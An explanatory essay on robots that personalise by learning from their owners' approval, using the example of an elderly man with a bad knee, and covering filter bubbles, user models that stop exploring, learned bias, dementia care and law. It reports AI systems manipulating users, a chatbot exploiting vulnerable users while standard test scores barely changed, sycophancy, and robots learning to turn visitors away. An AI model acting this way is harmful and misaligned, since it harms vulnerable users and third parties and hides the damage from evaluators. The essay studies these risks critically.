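Any of these can happen without the others. He might hear one kind of news for a year and keep the opinions he had. A robot that reads him a wide range of news might still badly underestimate what his knee can do. A filter bubble is a narrowed range of information or experience, produced by a system that selects what a person already likes. It doesn't necessarily harden anyone's views, so researchers have had to test for that separately.

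### One kind of news

A robot that always picks the highest-scoring option turns a slight preference into a complete one. Suppose that ten of the day's fifty stories are about the disliked party's failings, and that the man approves of 65 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the rest. If the robot reads him five stories and maximises approval, it will take all five from those ten, though they make up only a fifth of the day's news. On average, this earns the robot only 0.2 more approvals a day than a proportionate selection of one such story and four others (3.25 against 3.05).

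Andriella and colleagues warn that a companion robot that filters news like this could isolate people politically or socially. They argue by analogy with recommender systems, where they consider filter bubbles well documented. The evidence from large experiments on those systems is more mixed, especially on attitudes.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked and worked like YouTube and ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched up to five videos and chose each new one from four suggestions. For some people, three of the four suggestions mostly took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an even split. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched and how long they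 stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. There was also no detectable polarising effect in the fourth experiment, which showed some people increasingly extreme videos.

Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from longer exposure or on a few susceptible people. Longer experiments have had mixed results. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta reduced the number of posts from like-minded sources on Facebook in one experiment and replaced the algorithm's selection with a chronological feed in another. Neither change affected polarisation.

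Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did find a small effect in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the 2024 US election, they used a browser extension to test new ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people. A control group kept its normal feeds. The others got one of five new ranking methods, which promoted content such as constructive posts, posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans, or news from a range of reliable outlets.

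On average, the new methods reduced affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the other party compared with one's own, by 0.027 standard deviations. That would move an average person from the 50th to about the 51st percentile. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 points, which reversed about two and a half years of growth in the United States, where the gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and Stray and colleagues expect that changing a whole platform would have a larger effect.

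A feed that pushes in one direction can also shift opinions. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 users to one or the other for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations, or from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. The switch had no significant effect on which party they supported or on affective polarisation.

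The algorithm promoted conservative posts to everyone, so it didn't create a filter bubble in the usual sense. Such posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political content that Democrats saw with the algorithm and 5.4 per cent without it. A robot that follows the man's approval would instead push him towards whatever he already likes, so the experiment is better evidence that choosing what people see can influence them than that showing them what they already like does.

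Switching the algorithm off didn't move opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts stayed in their feeds after it was switched off. They add that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. If the same happens with robots, turning off personalisation won't restore the man's old news habits, because he will still have the programmes he came to like while it was on.

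The evidence shows that selection changes what people consume, and that attitudes can move a little over weeks or months. It doesn't support the claim that a robot would radicalise most people by reading them agreeable news. A robot could have more influence than a feed, since someone who hears five stories read aloud has fewer chances to come across something else than someone who scrolls past a hundred posts. But the man can also hear other views from his television and his daughter.

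A robot can also discuss the news with its user. In an experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, a single conversation moved people's opinions towards the model's position. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that one conversation made people surer they had been right in a quarrel. The second result is closer to a hardened prejudice, but neither experiment followed people through months of such conversations.

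### A user model that stops changing

Suppose the robot can offer the man seated leg exercises, which he knows, or practice on the bottom stair, which is new. He wants to reach his bedroom, so he would approve of the stair practice 70 per cent of the time and the seated exercises 60 per cent. The robot tries each once, then always picks the one with the higher average approval so far.

| Seated exercises, first try | Stair, first try | Chance | What the robot does next |
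|---|---|---|---|
| He approves | He approves | 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% | The averages are equal, so it keeps comparing |
| He approves | He doesn't | 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% | It offers only the seated exercises |
| He doesn't | He approves | 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% | It offers only the stair |
| He doesn't | He doesn't | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% | The averages are equal, so it keeps comparing |

In 18 per cent of cases, the robot never offers the stair again. The stair's average stays at zero, and the average for the seated exercises can't fall to zero because he has already approved of them once. Because of one bad morning, the robot has dropped the exercise he would have liked better, and over the next hundred days he approves about 60 times instead of 70. Some of the ties will also end with the robot stuck on the seated exercises, so the total risk is higher than 18 per cent.

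The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the robot overrates the seated exercises, it keeps offering them, he keeps refusing, and its estimate comes down. But if the robot underrates the stair, it stops offering it and gets no more evidence. Bai et al. (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, discuss earlier research on this pattern in people, which psychologists call the hot-stove effect. Someone who has a bad experience avoids repeating it, and so doesn't learn that it was unusual. So the errors that remain in a user model are mostly underestimates of things the person has rarely tried.

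The robot's records will look like a success, as they did when it stopped giving the morning prompts. It predicts that he will approve of the seated exercises about 60 per cent of the time, and he does. Its estimate for the stair is wrong by 70 percentage points, but this never counts as an error because the robot never tests it. If it tried the stair again and he enjoyed it, the records would show a failed prediction. A company that judged its robots by how well they predict their owners' approval would prefer a robot that never retries the stair. For this reason, Andriella and colleagues want outside auditors to check how wide a range of behaviour a user model still allows, as well as how well it predicts.

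The example also assumes that the man stays the same, but his knee should get better over the weeks while the robot's estimate for the stair stays at zero. Andriella and colleagues warn that a rehabilitation robot that keeps underestimating people can affect what they are able to do. If he never practises on the stair, he may eventually be unable to climb it, which would make the estimate correct. They add that people may come to see a robot's behaviour towards them as a reflection of who they are. After a year of seated exercises, he might describe himself as someone who can't manage stairs.

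### The visitors he treats coldly

Suppose a carer with a foreign accent once arrived late and was rude to the man. Since then, he has been curt with anyone who has a similar accent. He thanks the robot when it tells these visitors he is asleep, and complains when it shows them in. The robot learns to keep them waiting and to greet them in fewer words. This behaviour resembles a cultural stereotype, but the robot learned it from the man's reactions, not from its designer.

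A new physiotherapist with the same accent comes to the door. The robot greets her coldly, she is brief in return, and the man takes her manner as further proof that he was right. Or the robot sends her away and he never meets her. Each step is plausible, but the sequence as a whole is hypothetical.

There is better evidence for one part of it, which is that people form false impressions of others when past rewards decide whom they meet. Bai et al. had people play a game set in an imaginary city with four invented groups. In each of 40 rounds, the player met someone who might help their business, and earned a cent if the person did. Members of every group helped 90 per cent of the time. The second of two experiments had 2,005 players. Some chose whom to meet, others met people at random, and others only watched a previous player's choices and results. They then estimated how often each group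 helped:

| How players met people | Estimate for the top group | Estimate for the bottom group |
|---|---|---|
| They chose for themselves | 84% | 52% |
| They watched another player's choices and results | 89% | 54% |
| They met people at random | 90% | 68% |

The gap was 22 points even when meetings were random, probably because the comparison sets each player's best impression against their worst. It was 32 points for players who chose for themselves and 35 for those who watched. The watchers are most like the man, since he meets the people his robot lets in. He could therefore form a false impression from the robot's selection, even on days when he turned nobody away himself.

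In the first experiment, the researchers told some players beforehand that one group was warmer and more competent than the others. These players saw even larger differences between groups that were in fact equal. The man also starts with a prejudice, so selective contact could make it stronger.

The game greatly simplifies real life. A one-cent reward is not much like a visit, and players judged the groups more accurately when the groups did differ in how often they helped. But the game shows why nobody may notice the problem. Players who stuck with one group lost nothing, because the other groups would have helped just as often, so only the people they stopped meeting could lose out. A robot in the man's home could likewise keep its approval high while turning away pleasant visitors.

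Language models can form biases in the same way, even about groups that don't exist. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models played a hiring game from *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, a study of how people come to stereotype others. The player fills jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor with candidates from four invented groups, and learns after each choice whether the hire worked out. Every candidate has a 90 per cent chance of success in every job.

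The researchers measured how strongly players sorted the groups into different kinds of work. A score of 0 means every group had an even mix of four types of job, and 2 means every group did only one type. Random hiring scores 0.25, because 40 rounds are too few for a perfectly even mix. People scored 0.84, and the most advanced models averaged 1.39. Which group got which jobs varied from one run to the next, so the models were mostly reacting to early luck and not to associations from their training. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than their predecessors, though all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

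When Wu and colleagues cut the chance of success to 10 per cent, most models sorted the groups less, probably because repeated failure led them to try other candidates. So this kind of bias forms most easily when nearly everything goes well. A robot that uses a language model to decide how to receive visitors might start to favour one sort of person after a few pleasant visits, even if its owner had no prejudice.

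### How little researchers have measured with robots

None of the experiments on news feeds, imaginary cities or hiring involved a robot. Andriella and colleagues argue that a home robot could gradually narrow its owner's topics, routines and points of view, but they don't measure this. They acknowledge that researchers mostly judge personalised robots by efficiency, engagement or short-term success, and have paid much less attention to long-term consequences. A robot could do well on all three of those criteria even if it had narrowed its owner's life.

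A direct test would be simple but slow. Researchers could give the same robot to similar households, setting half the robots to always choose what had earned the most approval and the other half to try something different one day in ten. After six months, they could count the topics each owner had heard about and the people each had met, and have a physiotherapist test which exercises each owner could do. The physiotherapist's test would be especially useful because it wouldn't depend on the robot's records.

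### Exploration

A robot that occasionally tries an option that doesn't look best can recover from an early failure. Suppose the man's robot is stuck on the seated exercises and starts to offer the stair exercise on one day in ten. He approves of it 70 per cent of the time, but the first failure still counts. After seven more tries, its average approval should be about 4.9 out of 8, or 61 per cent, just enough to overtake the seated exercises. That would take seventy days, or thirty-five if the robot offered the stair exercise on one day in five.

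Exploration loses the robot approval when its low estimate was right. If he disliked the stair and approved of it only 20 per cent of the time, the robot would lose about four approvals every hundred days by trying it one day in ten.

The robot can reduce this drawback by exploring more at first and less as it gathers evidence. One method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible approval rates for each option. Each day, the robot draws one rate at random from each range and picks the option with the higher rate. If it starts by treating all rates as equally likely, it still has a one-in-six chance of choosing the stair next after one success for the seated exercises and one failure for the stair. As results accumulate, it chooses a poor option less and less often.

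Thompson sampling looks for a good option without accurately assessing all of them. Bai et al. ran 50 simulations in which a program used this method to choose among four groups that each helped 90 per cent of the time. The program still spent most of its 40 rounds with one group and underrated the others. Thompson sampling may therefore be good enough for choosing exercises, but it's a poor way to judge visitors fairly.

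A designer can also make variety part of the goal. When Wu and colleagues tried to make their models treat the groups more equally, telling them to aim for diversity as well as successful hires worked best. Raising the models' randomness setting or asking them to reason step by step had little effect. Huang and colleagues suggest a stricter approach, in which fairness is a requirement that the robot's ranking must meet. The same could work for news. If at most two stories in five could be about the disliked party, the man would hear three others a day, and the robot would lose only 0.15 approvals.

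People may like a more varied selection slightly less. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, adding news from varied outlets, up to 15 per cent of the feed, reduced affective polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations but also lowered people's ratings of their experience by 0.068. It didn't significantly improve their knowledge of the news. Promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones reduced polarisation by about as much without significantly worsening the experience, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But if a robot can adjust its own rate of exploration and learns only from approval, even a small drop in approval will teach it to explore less, so the designer would have to set a minimum rate.

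Some people find surprises worse than small annoyances. Andriella and colleagues point out that unpredictability can be very stressful for autistic children and may set back their therapy. They recommend introducing new things gradually and openly, with a carer or clinician involved where appropriate. The man's robot should try only exercises that his physiotherapist considers safe, because he could fall on the stairs.

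### Fading old data and asking again

Another remedy is to give old evidence less weight. Suppose the robot started from an assumption worth one success and one failure, and the man then failed on the stair five times in his first week. The robot would estimate his chance of success at 1 out of 7, or 14 per cent. If it halves the weight of each attempt every month, the five failures count as 0.625 of a failure after three months. The estimate rises to 1 out of 2.625, or 38 per cent, even if he has not tried again. A robot that offers anything with at least a one-in-three chance of success would now offer the stair again.

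But the robot also forgets things that are still true. If he fell because of a loose stair carpet that nobody has fixed, the fall is just as relevant three months later. Different facts therefore need different lifetimes, which the designer has to guess. As his record fades, the robot's estimate also moves back towards its starting assumption, which may be a stereotype about 78-year-olds.

Andriella and colleagues recommend deleting or resetting a user model when someone stops using the robot. If the company gave this man's model to another patient, that person would start with limits based on someone else's first week after an operation.

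The robot can also monitor its user model for conclusions that are old or that recent behaviour contradicts, and then ask the user about them, as Andriella and colleagues suggest. If the robot asks "Are you happy with your exercises?", the man may say yes because he has forgotten the stair. But asking "You found the stair hard in March. Would you like to try it again?" reminds him of what he has been missing.

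Questions take up his time and patience. If the model contains fifty conclusions and the robot checks each one every month, he must answer nearly two questions a day. The robot could ask only about old conclusions that affect much of its behaviour, but his answers might still reflect what it has taught him. After a year of seated exercises, he may sincerely say that he can't manage the stair, and only trying it would show whether he is right.

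### A profile he can correct

The man could correct some mistakes if he could see them. A screen might show "Can't manage the stair: one attempt, 3 March", with a button to delete the entry. He could see from the date and the number of attempts how weak the evidence is. Andriella and colleagues stress that a robot should disclose what it has inferred about a person as well as what it has recorded. Someone who knows only that the robot films his exercises can't object to the conclusion it drew from them.

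One example is a robot that provides mental exercises for older people with mild cognitive impairment. Users can reject its recommendations, choose other exercises or switch off the adaptation for a while. Therapists regularly check the robot's model of each user for outdated assumptions, because someone who has come to accept the robot's low estimate of their abilities probably won't correct it.

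Written notes are easier to correct than a profile made of numbers. The robot could translate the numbers into sentences, but the translation might leave out what determines its behaviour. Like customisation, an editable profile mostly helps people who have the time and confidence to use it. In a shared home, it also raises a privacy problem, since a man's daughter might open the screen and read what the robot has inferred about his health or moods.

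Letting people correct their profiles helps only if they disagree with what the profiles contain. If a man's profile includes "Prefers not to see visitors with a foreign accent", he may be ashamed and delete it, but the robot will learn the preference again if he keeps thanking it for sending those visitors away. He may also agree with the entry and leave it there. The profile is then accurate, but the robot still turns away a physiotherapist who has a foreign accent.

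## Which behaviour one person's approval should not control

An accurate profile doesn't protect the visitors the man dislikes. Someone has to decide that his approval doesn't control how the robot treats visitors, and then work out what else it shouldn't control.

### Individual preferences or an average

Most of the debate about this concerns language models, but it also applies to robots that use them to speak. A company usually trains its model on ratings from many people and gives every user the same model. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a June 2026 position paper by Cristina Gârbacea, argues that this serves an average user who may not exist. If 60 per cent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful ones, everyone gets a direct model.

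The mismatch grows with the number of things people disagree about. Suppose robot owners split 60 to 40 on three unrelated questions: how direct, how formal and how detailed the robot should be. A robot that follows the majority on each question will suit only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, of owners on all three.

There can also be very few raters. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, point to one project in which about 20 people supplied 80 per cent of the ratings. They consider such a model already personalised, but to the tastes of strangers. They see benefits in learning from each user instead, for example for people who speak a dialect or have a disability, but they worry about what happens if nobody sets limits.

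Gârbacea argues that personalisation helps people with minority tastes without making the majority worse off. That is plausible for how the robot talks to the man when they are alone. But if he likes it to be curt with visitors, the visitors are worse off. Kirk and colleagues argue for limits partly because of such effects on other people. They think it may be acceptable for someone to have a rude or sarcastic model, but not a racist one. They also warn that if each model confirms its own user's views, people may end up with little common ground.

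Gârbacea replies that a model can adapt its style to each user and still apply the same standards of accuracy and safety to everyone. Both papers therefore accept limits, and they differ mostly on how much to leave to the individual within them.

Limits are hard to enforce when every copy of a robot behaves differently, because an inspector who tests one learns little about the others. For instance, Williams and colleagues' chatbot exploited a few vulnerable users while its scores on standard tests barely changed. Common standards would have to include tests with many kinds of user, especially vulnerable ones.

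A detailed profile also makes manipulation easier. A robot that has learned its owner is lonely, for example, can use that against him. Gârbacea answers that averaging people's preferences manipulates them too, by pushing everyone towards the majority's norms. This is the weaker reply, because a robot that is too formal for its owner is only a nuisance.

Whoever sets the limits may impose their own tastes, just as the raters did. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that any limit is a contentious value judgement, and that too many would remove the benefits of personalisation. Gârbacea suggests setting limits through open deliberation and letting people contest them. Neither paper includes a test of its proposal on users. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent for personalised models on a benchmark called LaMP, which is evidence that a model can learn someone's preferences but doesn't show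 that the person is better off when it follows them.

### Sorting the robot's behaviour

Gârbacea sorts behaviour mainly by whom it affects. A system can freely adapt things that mostly affect the user, such as tone and level of detail. Sensitive subjects and vulnerable users call for safeguards. Facts, safety and anything that could harm other people should stay the same for everyone. In the man's home, this might look as follows:

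| Behaviour | What his approval may change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, pace and distance | Anything within safe limits | It speaks more slowly and stops 65 cm from his chair |
| Reminders, advice and news | The manner freely, the substance only after a check | It moves the exercise prompt to after lunch, but doesn't drop it just because he grumbles |
| Safety, honesty and treatment of others | Nothing that lowers the standard | It greets every visitor politely, even if he would rather it didn't |

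To check a change, the robot looks at something other than his reaction at that moment, such as the goal he set on Sunday evening, the number of stairs he can climb, or his physiotherapist's opinion. The more a change could harm him, the stronger the check should be. The robot need only tell him if it moves a reminder by an hour, but before it stops reminding him about his tablets, it should involve whoever prescribed them.

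Kirk and colleagues add a rule that the company supplying the model must block what the law forbids. Under the same rule, that company or the one that builds the product can add its own restrictions, and the user chooses among the behaviours that remain. Nobody can override a restriction set at a higher level, so the man couldn't get his robot to break one by praising it.

To keep a behaviour fixed, a designer has to take it out of the reward altogether. If a robot loses one point for being curt with a visitor and gains two when its user thanks it, it will learn to be curt. A penalty of three points would stop this, but only until the user thanks it twice. If the designer instead removes curt greetings from the robot's options before it scores them, praise cannot bring them back.

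### Hard cases

The man likes his tea quickly, and he can decide how fast the robot crosses an empty room. But when it carries a full cup past his bad knee, its speed affects his safety. Similarly, a loud voice suits someone who is hard of hearing, but it violates his privacy if the robot uses it to announce his medication in front of a neighbour. The designer therefore has to consider what a behaviour does in each situation, because sorting the items on the settings menu isn't enough.

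**Voice.** *Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021), a paper on personalised robots in dementia care, discusses using a carer's face or voice to get someone to go to bed, take medication or eat. The person may believe the carer is really there. A man who asks for his daughter's voice and understands that a robot is speaking has chosen a setting, but if his daughter picks her own voice because he will obey it, she is deceiving him, even if she does it for his health.

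**Honesty with visitors.** The robot shouldn't tell the neighbour that the man is asleep when he isn't, even though he thanks it for doing so. It can say, "He isn't seeing anyone this afternoon," which protects his privacy without deceiving the neighbour.

**Honesty and dementia.** Suppose a woman with dementia asks when her husband, who died years ago, will be home. If the robot tells her he is dead, she may grieve as if for the first time, but answering "at six" would be a lie. *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (2025) sets the design goal "Connect, not correct", meaning that the robot should use its activities to build a relationship rather than focus on the person's mistakes. The robot could do this without lying by saying, "Tell me about him."

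A fixed rule of honesty should therefore stop the robot from saying false things, but require it to correct a person's mistake only if the mistake could do harm. If the woman wrongly says she has taken her tablet, the robot has to address the mistake, for example by checking the box with her.

If the man explicitly asks for only news stories about the party he dislikes, he may have them, just as he may buy a partisan newspaper. He should know what he has chosen, so the robot should tell him it is leaving out other stories and offer them from time to time. If the robot inferred the same selection from his smiles, he would not have chosen it.

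### When people disagree

These rules assume that the robot knows whose wishes to follow. In care, patients and carers may both have good reasons for wanting different things. Civit (2026) presented a method for such cases at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* is a three-page summary of that doctoral research. The details are in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* by Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025).

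Their robot gives older people tests of balance and walking. When a test goes wrong, it has to decide whether to repeat it:

1. The patient and the carer choose their reasons from a list that the researchers drew up with patients and health professionals. One reason might be "I'm short on time".
2. The robot adds reasons from its own observations, such as a loss of balance.
3. Each reason has a weight between 0 and 1. It can count for or against an option, or strengthen or weaken another reason.
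4. For each option, the robot adds up the reasons for it and subtracts the reasons against it. The result is called E.
5. Both options start with a strength of 0.5. The robot raises an option's strength if E is positive and lowers it if E is negative, by 0.5 × E² / (1 + E²).
6. It picks the stronger option. If they tie, it can ask the people involved for more reasons.

Suppose the man's daughter wants his robot to insist on today's exercises, but he wants to skip them. She gives two reasons, that he asked the robot to push him and that he missed yesterday's session. He gives one, that his knee hurts. If every reason has a weight of 0.5, E for insisting is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The strength of insisting rises to 0.6 and that of skipping falls to 0.4, so the robot insists.

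Then he stumbles as he gets up. The robot adds the reason "he may fall", which also starts at 0.5, and the same formula raises it to 0.6 because the stumble supports it. E for insisting is now 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Insisting drops to 0.495 and skipping rises to 0.505, so the robot lets him skip. Civit and colleagues get the same numbers in their example, where a loss of balance leads the robot not to repeat a test.

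The daughter can see why the decision changed, which is one advantage over a learned reward. She can also dispute it, for example by saying that he tripped over the rug. The robot can take this into account at once, without retraining.

But the method favours people who give many reasons. If the man says only "I don't want to", with the maximum weight of 1, and his daughter gives three reasons at 0.5 each, E for insisting is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the robot insists. She could gain an advantage by splitting one reason into two. Civit and colleagues suggest a safeguard that detects attempts to manipulate the result, but they haven't built it.

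The list of reasons can also determine the outcome in advance. The researchers checked every combination of reasons that could arise if the patient wanted to repeat a test and the carer didn't. With equal weights, the robot repeated the test in only 1.6 per cent of the 128 combinations, mostly because so many of them included a risk of falling. When the carer wanted to repeat the test and the patient didn't, the robot repeated it in 13.4 per cent of 262,144 combinations. These figures show how cautious the designers made the robot before any patient expressed a wish, but they don't predict how often it would make each decision in a clinic, because some combinations are much more likely than others.

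Each reason also needs a weight. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights from the user's ranking of the reasons. An ordinary preference counts as one step and a strong one as, for example, three. If someone strongly prefers safety to relaxation and has an ordinary preference for relaxation over enjoyment, there are four steps in all. Spacing these steps equally between 0.8 and 0.2 gives weights of 0.8 for safety, 0.35 for relaxation and 0.2 for enjoyment.

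The researchers applied this to a simulated robot that feeds someone who can't eat unaided. Eating slowly is less stressful, but it is boring and leaves less time with a visiting niece. Eating fast carries a small risk of swallowing trouble. When the reasons have equal weight, the robot feeds the person fast, because that option scores 0.505 and feeding slowly scores 0.5. With the safety-first ranking above, feeding slowly wins by 0.54 to 0.40. With some rankings that put the safety reasons last, the robot feeds the person fast again.

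So this method lets other reasons outweigh safety, whereas the sorting above keeps safety fixed. A designer could combine the two by having a clinician set a maximum feeding speed and using this method to choose the pace below it.

An engineer's choice of formula could also change the decision a patient gets. In 30,000 random cases, two of the three formulas the researchers compared gave the same pace at least 96 per cent of the time, but the third gave a different pace from each of them in 15 to 19 per cent of cases.

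Civit was still planning the user studies in 2026. The calculations show that the method responds sensibly to new reasons, but nobody has yet shown that patients and carers find its decisions fair. Civit and colleagues also consider giving more weight to a carer's medical reasons. They say this could improve decisions, but warn that it could favour carers at the expense of patients' autonomy.

### Households and visitors

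In a shared home, a robot that adds up approval will favour whoever expresses it most. Suppose the daughter moves in for a month. Her father likes the radio on at breakfast and thanks the robot every time, which adds one point a day. She dislikes the radio just as much but complains only one morning in five, which subtracts an average of 0.2 points a day. The daily total averages +0.8, so the robot keeps the radio on. The robot could reduce this bias by asking both of them the same question, or by letting them take turns.

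Visitors have even less say, since they never agreed to live with a robot. Andriella and colleagues point out that a home robot may record people other than its owner. Because it moves around, visitors can't easily tell what it can see. It can also draw out information that a fixed camera would never get, by starting a conversation. The owner's privacy is also at risk, because a visitor who sees how the robot treats the owner may guess that the owner is ill.

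The paper leaves open who should be able to delete a recording that includes a visitor. Until there are better rules, a cautiously designed robot would keep nothing about visitors after they leave unless they agree, and wouldn't change how it treats them based on the owner's reactions. This would also have protected the physiotherapist with the foreign accent.

### Dementia, dependence and paternalism

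Dementia makes a person's approval harder to interpret. Kubota and colleagues explain that many people with dementia become more confused and agitated late in the day. A song that someone enjoys in the morning may upset her in the evening. Her abilities and wishes also change as the condition progresses. Her smile is also less reliable evidence of approval, because one program for analysing faces was fairly accurate for older adults without dementia but much less accurate for those with it.

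A carer told the researchers about a woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer who felt ill and wanted only popsicles, sometimes more than ten a day. The popsicles gave her joy but upset her stomach and affected her blood sugar. Carers suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse her, so that they didn't have to.

If the robot always obeyed her, she might harm herself without understanding the risk. If it always refused, it would take away one of her few pleasures, and the same logic could justify physically restraining her. Kubota and colleagues also discuss letting the robot explain the problem, offer something else or change the subject. A personalised robot would be good at this because it has learned what she likes. But if it distracts her until she forgets what she asked for, it has still overruled her, even though they never argued.

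Putting health and safety before autonomy, which they expect robots will have to do as human carers do, is too simple a rule for this case. The woman's blood sugar matters a great deal if she has years to live, but the popsicles may matter more if she has a few weeks. A robot can't settle this with a dietary rule, so her doctor and family should decide with her, as far as she can take part, and review the decision as her condition changes.

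Carers seem to want such a division of labour. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), a study with nine participants, found that carers didn't expect a robot to replace human decisions when the risk was high. It also advises against treating every moment of disorientation as a problem to correct. Someone who thinks it is Tuesday when it is Wednesday may need no help unless she has a hospital appointment that day.

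**Comfort and therapy.** Memory exercises that are too easy may do no good, but ones that are too hard can cause frustration and even depression, so the robot can't ignore how the person feels. Kubota and colleagues cite work by Tapus and others in which a robot adjusted the difficulty of a game to how well people with dementia performed, rather than to their approval. Their performance, engagement and enjoyment all improved.

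**Loss of skill.** Suppose the man can make his own tea slowly, but the robot makes it in half the time and he thanks it every morning. After a few months, he may no longer be confident enough to carry a kettle. Andriella and colleagues warn that too much help can lead people to lose skills and confidence and to stop trying. They mention a care home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. If the company withdraws the robot, someone who has come to depend on it may no longer be able to manage alone.

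The evidence comes mostly from other fields and individual examples, so it doesn't show how common this would be with home robots. A maker could find out by testing every few months what owners can do without help. The robot could also wait before it steps in, or do only the part the owner finds difficult, such as carrying a full kettle.

**Paternalism.** A robot that keeps refusing to help a resident "for his own good" has the opposite fault. In the interviews for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), all the groups agreed that a resident's autonomy should come before care. One relative said of the robot, "It should motivate but not decide." The groups made exceptions for safety. For instance, staff might not be able to find residents who sent the robot away and walked back to their rooms alone. The study advises designers to look for ways to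 preserve both safety and independence before trading one for the other. The robot might let a resident walk alone but tell staff, with her knowledge, where she is going.

Carers also have interests. One participant in the study of disorientation hoped that a robot could get someone back to bed without disturbing the carer. An exhausted carer's need for sleep is a legitimate reason for this, but the robot's designers should record it as the carer's reason. Otherwise, going back to bed can look like a benefit to the patient, who may have got up because they wanted a glass of water.

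### Five recommendations and how far researchers have tested them

Andriella and colleagues make five recommendations for personalised robots. They didn't test them as a set, and their worked example, the robot for mental exercises whose users can reject its suggestions, is hypothetical. Other studies provide some evidence about individual parts:

| Recommendation | In the man's home | Related evidence |
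|---|---|---|
| Ask whether personalisation is needed | A timetable and a yes-or-no question may be enough | The CARESSES trial found no significant difference between robots with and without cultural knowledge |
| Prevent too much trust and engagement | The robot shows him his progress on the stairs and doesn't try to keep him talking | Some instructions made chatbots less sycophantic, but users rated one such chatbot lower |
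| Let people oversee and override the robot | He can pause it, reset it or reject its suggestions | With six adults, a robot whose supervisor could correct it seemed to work best |
| Check repeatedly for bias | Someone compares how it receives different visitors | Researchers have found and reduced bias in language models that played a hiring game |
| Define who is responsible | The maker, the physiotherapist and the daughter each know what they answer for | None of these experiments tested it |

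The first recommendation is the easiest to test, because researchers can compare a personalised robot with a simpler one. It is also the easiest for a company to skip, because personalisation helps sell robots. Andriella and colleagues add that some older people find a companion robot infantilising and undignified, so a fair comparison should also include having no robot.

The advice on trust includes teaching users how the robot works and what it can't do. This may help the man with the bad knee, but someone with dementia may not remember the explanation. In that case, the designer has to restrict what the robot can do rather than rely on the user to be sceptical.

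They recommend that the user approve certain unprompted actions beforehand, such as nonessential reminders. The robot can't ask each time, because "May I remind you about your exercises?" is already a reminder. The user could approve a week's reminders on Sunday, when he is thinking about his goals. They also want the robot to show when it is recording and to let the user choose how much it senses and remembers in different situations. For example, he might allow a camera during exercises but not at dinner.

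A check for bias should cover the robot's sensing as well as its decisions. If its camera reads some people's faces badly, the robot will learn the wrong preferences from them, even if the rest of its program is fair.

Responsibility is hard to assign because several companies may supply parts of one robot, and its owner changes its behaviour by using it. If the man stops exercising after months of praising the robot for letting him skip his exercises, the maker could say he trained it himself, but the maker chose to let praise control the exercises. A log of what the robot learned, and when, would at least help establish what happened.

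### What the law covers

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. They can cover a home robot, but they don't forbid learning from approval.

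A distorting effect is enough, even if nobody intended it. The word "purposefully" may still leave doubt about whether the manipulation ban covers a robot that learned manipulative techniques by itself. The vulnerability ban doesn't contain that word, so it better fits a robot that learns to exploit a person's dementia. Coaxing the healthy teacher to rest would probably not count as causing significant harm.

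The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to an independent guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it kept the existing bans and added two, which took effect on 2 December. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* attributes the new bans to concern about "nudifier" apps and child sexual abuse material, so they have little bearing on robots that learn from approval.

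California's 2025 law, *Companion chatbots*, probably covers talking companion robots. Section 22601 of the state's Business and Professions Code defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet social needs and can sustain a relationship. The law's main duties are to tell users they are talking to an AI, respond to suicidal thoughts and protect minors. It doesn't regulate what the system learns from praise.

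New York's law fits a home robot even more closely. ElliQ retains a user's history and starts conversations unprompted, and the law refers to both, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes.
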